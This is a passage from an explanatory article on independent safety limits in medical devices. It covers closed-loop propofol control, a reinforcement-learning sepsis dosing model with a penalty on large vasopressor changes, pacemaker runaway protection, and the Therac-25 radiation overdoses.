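For some people there may be no dose that is both safe and sufficient. Yousefi and colleagues cite a study of 12 patients aged 70 to 85 who received propofol alone. The drug had half of its maximum effect on blood pressure at about 2 micrograms per milliliter, but half of its maximum effect on consciousness required more than 7. A limit that protected blood pressure could therefore have left these patients awake. Anesthesiologists normally add an opioid, which greatly reduces the propofol a patient needs, but a limiter that controls only propofol can't add one.

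Several closed-loop systems have worked in human trials, but those trials did not test the verified limits. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomized 180 surgical patients and found better control with the closed loop. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning that was more accurate and stable than a conventional one in healthy volunteers. The system in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* got safety mechanisms only in a later version, because the first was meant to show whether the control algorithm worked. In all these settings, an anesthesiologist can take over at once.

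### A learned model for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses a published model that recommends doses of both. The model learned from intensive-care records by reinforcement learning. At each step it chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, so the fifth level works as a fixed ceiling.

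The team, led from the University of York, looked for dangers that this ceiling would not prevent. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers considered what would happen if staff gave the vasopressor late, unnecessarily or not at all, or gave the wrong one. They also listed a sudden change between consecutive doses as a hazard. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team traced this hazard to 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to unsuitable training data.

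The researchers defined a large change in vasopressor dose as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, roughly a jump from none to the highest level or back. They then checked the records and recommendations for 2,160 patients.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one large change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3% |
| Original model | 35% |
| Modified model | 8% |

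To modify the model, the researchers gave it the latest change in dose as an input and added a penalty to its training:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0),

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The typical dose at the highest level is 0.786, so a jump from zero exceeds the threshold by only 0.036. Unless λ is large, the penalty for the very jump the team wanted to prevent is small. In any case, a penalty makes large changes rarer without ruling them out. The team considered its requirement met, although 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

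A limiter placed after the model could block such jumps completely, for example by letting the dose move only one level at a time. In an insulin pump, a rule like this did harm by forcing delivery when the controller had proposed none, but patients on vasopressors need the dose reduced gradually. Clinicians still made large changes in 3% of patients, perhaps with good reason in some cases, and a strict limit would have blocked those too.

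Jia and colleagues leave the final decision to a doctor, who writes down a dose before seeing the model's recommendation. Researchers can then measure how much the recommendation changes the doctor's decision. Jia and colleagues have not tested the modified model in a clinical trial.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used penalties to retrain a related model, the AI Clinician. They defined four unsafe choices, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to someone with high blood pressure. Clinicians had made one of these choices at 2.2% of decision points, and the retrained model did so at 1.9%, or 18,929 times. Another unsafe choice was giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to someone with very low blood pressure, so a limiter can't fall back to a dose of zero for these patients.

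### Hardware limits in pacemakers

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses that make the heart beat. Many pacemakers use fixed rules to raise the rate when a motion sensor detects activity. In a rare fault called runaway, the device sends pulses far too fast. *Method and Apparatus for Safely Disabling Runaway Pacing Protection in a Cardiac* (2003), a patent application, notes that pacemakers have long included protection against runaway caused by software or hardware faults.

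In one widely used pacemaker design, a circuit between the part that sets the rate and the part that sends the pulses blocks any rate above a built-in maximum. Another patent document, *Heart Stimulator*, describes a monitoring circuit with its own clock, so that a fault in the main clock doesn't affect it. If the rate goes above the maximum, the circuit imposes a fixed rate for a set time. This is much better than sending no pulses, because some patients' hearts beat too slowly, or not at all, without the pacemaker.

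Even a hardware limit can fail. *Runaway pacemaker* describes four patients who came to the hospital close to fainting. Their pacemakers were producing bursts at 2,000 pulses a minute, possibly because the batteries were low. In *Runaway pacemaker caused by a stuck accelerometer* (1999), a jammed motion sensor drove the heart to 190 beats a minute. A limiter can't distinguish a false reading from a real one, whether the sensor measures motion or glucose, and it has to allow heart rates high enough for exercise.

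Doctors sometimes need to switch the protection off, for instance to interrupt an abnormal rhythm with a burst of fast pacing. The 2003 application describes how to do this safely. Without those precautions, the pacemaker would have the same weakness as a drug library with a basic mode.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. The machine's software followed fixed rules, and its errors were ordinary bugs.

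Earlier Therac models relied on hardware interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the machine is set up correctly. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, AECL removed many of them from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The older Therac-20 had the same software error that led to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its interlocks reduced the consequences. This is probably the best evidence for independent limits in any of these devices, because the same bug is rarely found both in a machine with a hardware limit and in one without.

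During the Therac-25 overdoses, the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the chambers measuring it, and they indicated a low dose. The manufacturer, AECL, also misjudged the risk. Its first risk analysis left out the software, and after an early accident it claimed that a repair to one switch had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude.

Early in 1987 the FDA concluded that software alone could not keep the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine safe. The corrections made by AECL, its manufacturer, included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. The circuit works whatever the cause of the overdose, even an undiscovered software bug. But in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

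### Fallbacks and the speed of harm

The times below are rough, and they vary with the patient and the fault.

| Device | Fallback | Harm from too much | Harm from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Programmed basal rate | Within hours | Within hours to days |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | Earlier constant setting | Within seconds to minutes, usually reversible | Symptoms return within minutes to hours |
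| Propofol infusion | Anesthesiologist takes over | Within minutes | Within minutes |
| Vasopressor infusion | Doctor or nurse decides | Within minutes | Within minutes |
| Pacemaker | Fixed pacing rate | Within seconds | Within seconds in some patients |
| Radiation machine | Beam off | Within a second | None at first, since treatment can resume later |

Whether a fixed limit works depends on how long each dose keeps acting, as well as how quickly the device can cause harm. A pacemaker can harm someone within seconds, but a maximum rate protects the patient well because the effect of each pulse is over before the next one. The same is largely true of brain stimulation. Insulin and propofol stay in the body, so devices that deliver them need to limit both the rate and the amount still active. Radiation damage adds up and nobody can undo it, so the cutoff has to act almost immediately.

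The fallback determines how readily a limiter can intervene. Turning off a radiation beam by mistake only delays the patient's treatment, so engineers can make the cutoff very sensitive. Stopping a vasopressor by mistake can be as dangerous as an overdose, so a person at the bedside has to decide whether to stop the drug. An insulin pump can return to the basal rate for a few hours without much risk if glucose is near target, but not if the patient already has too much active insulin.
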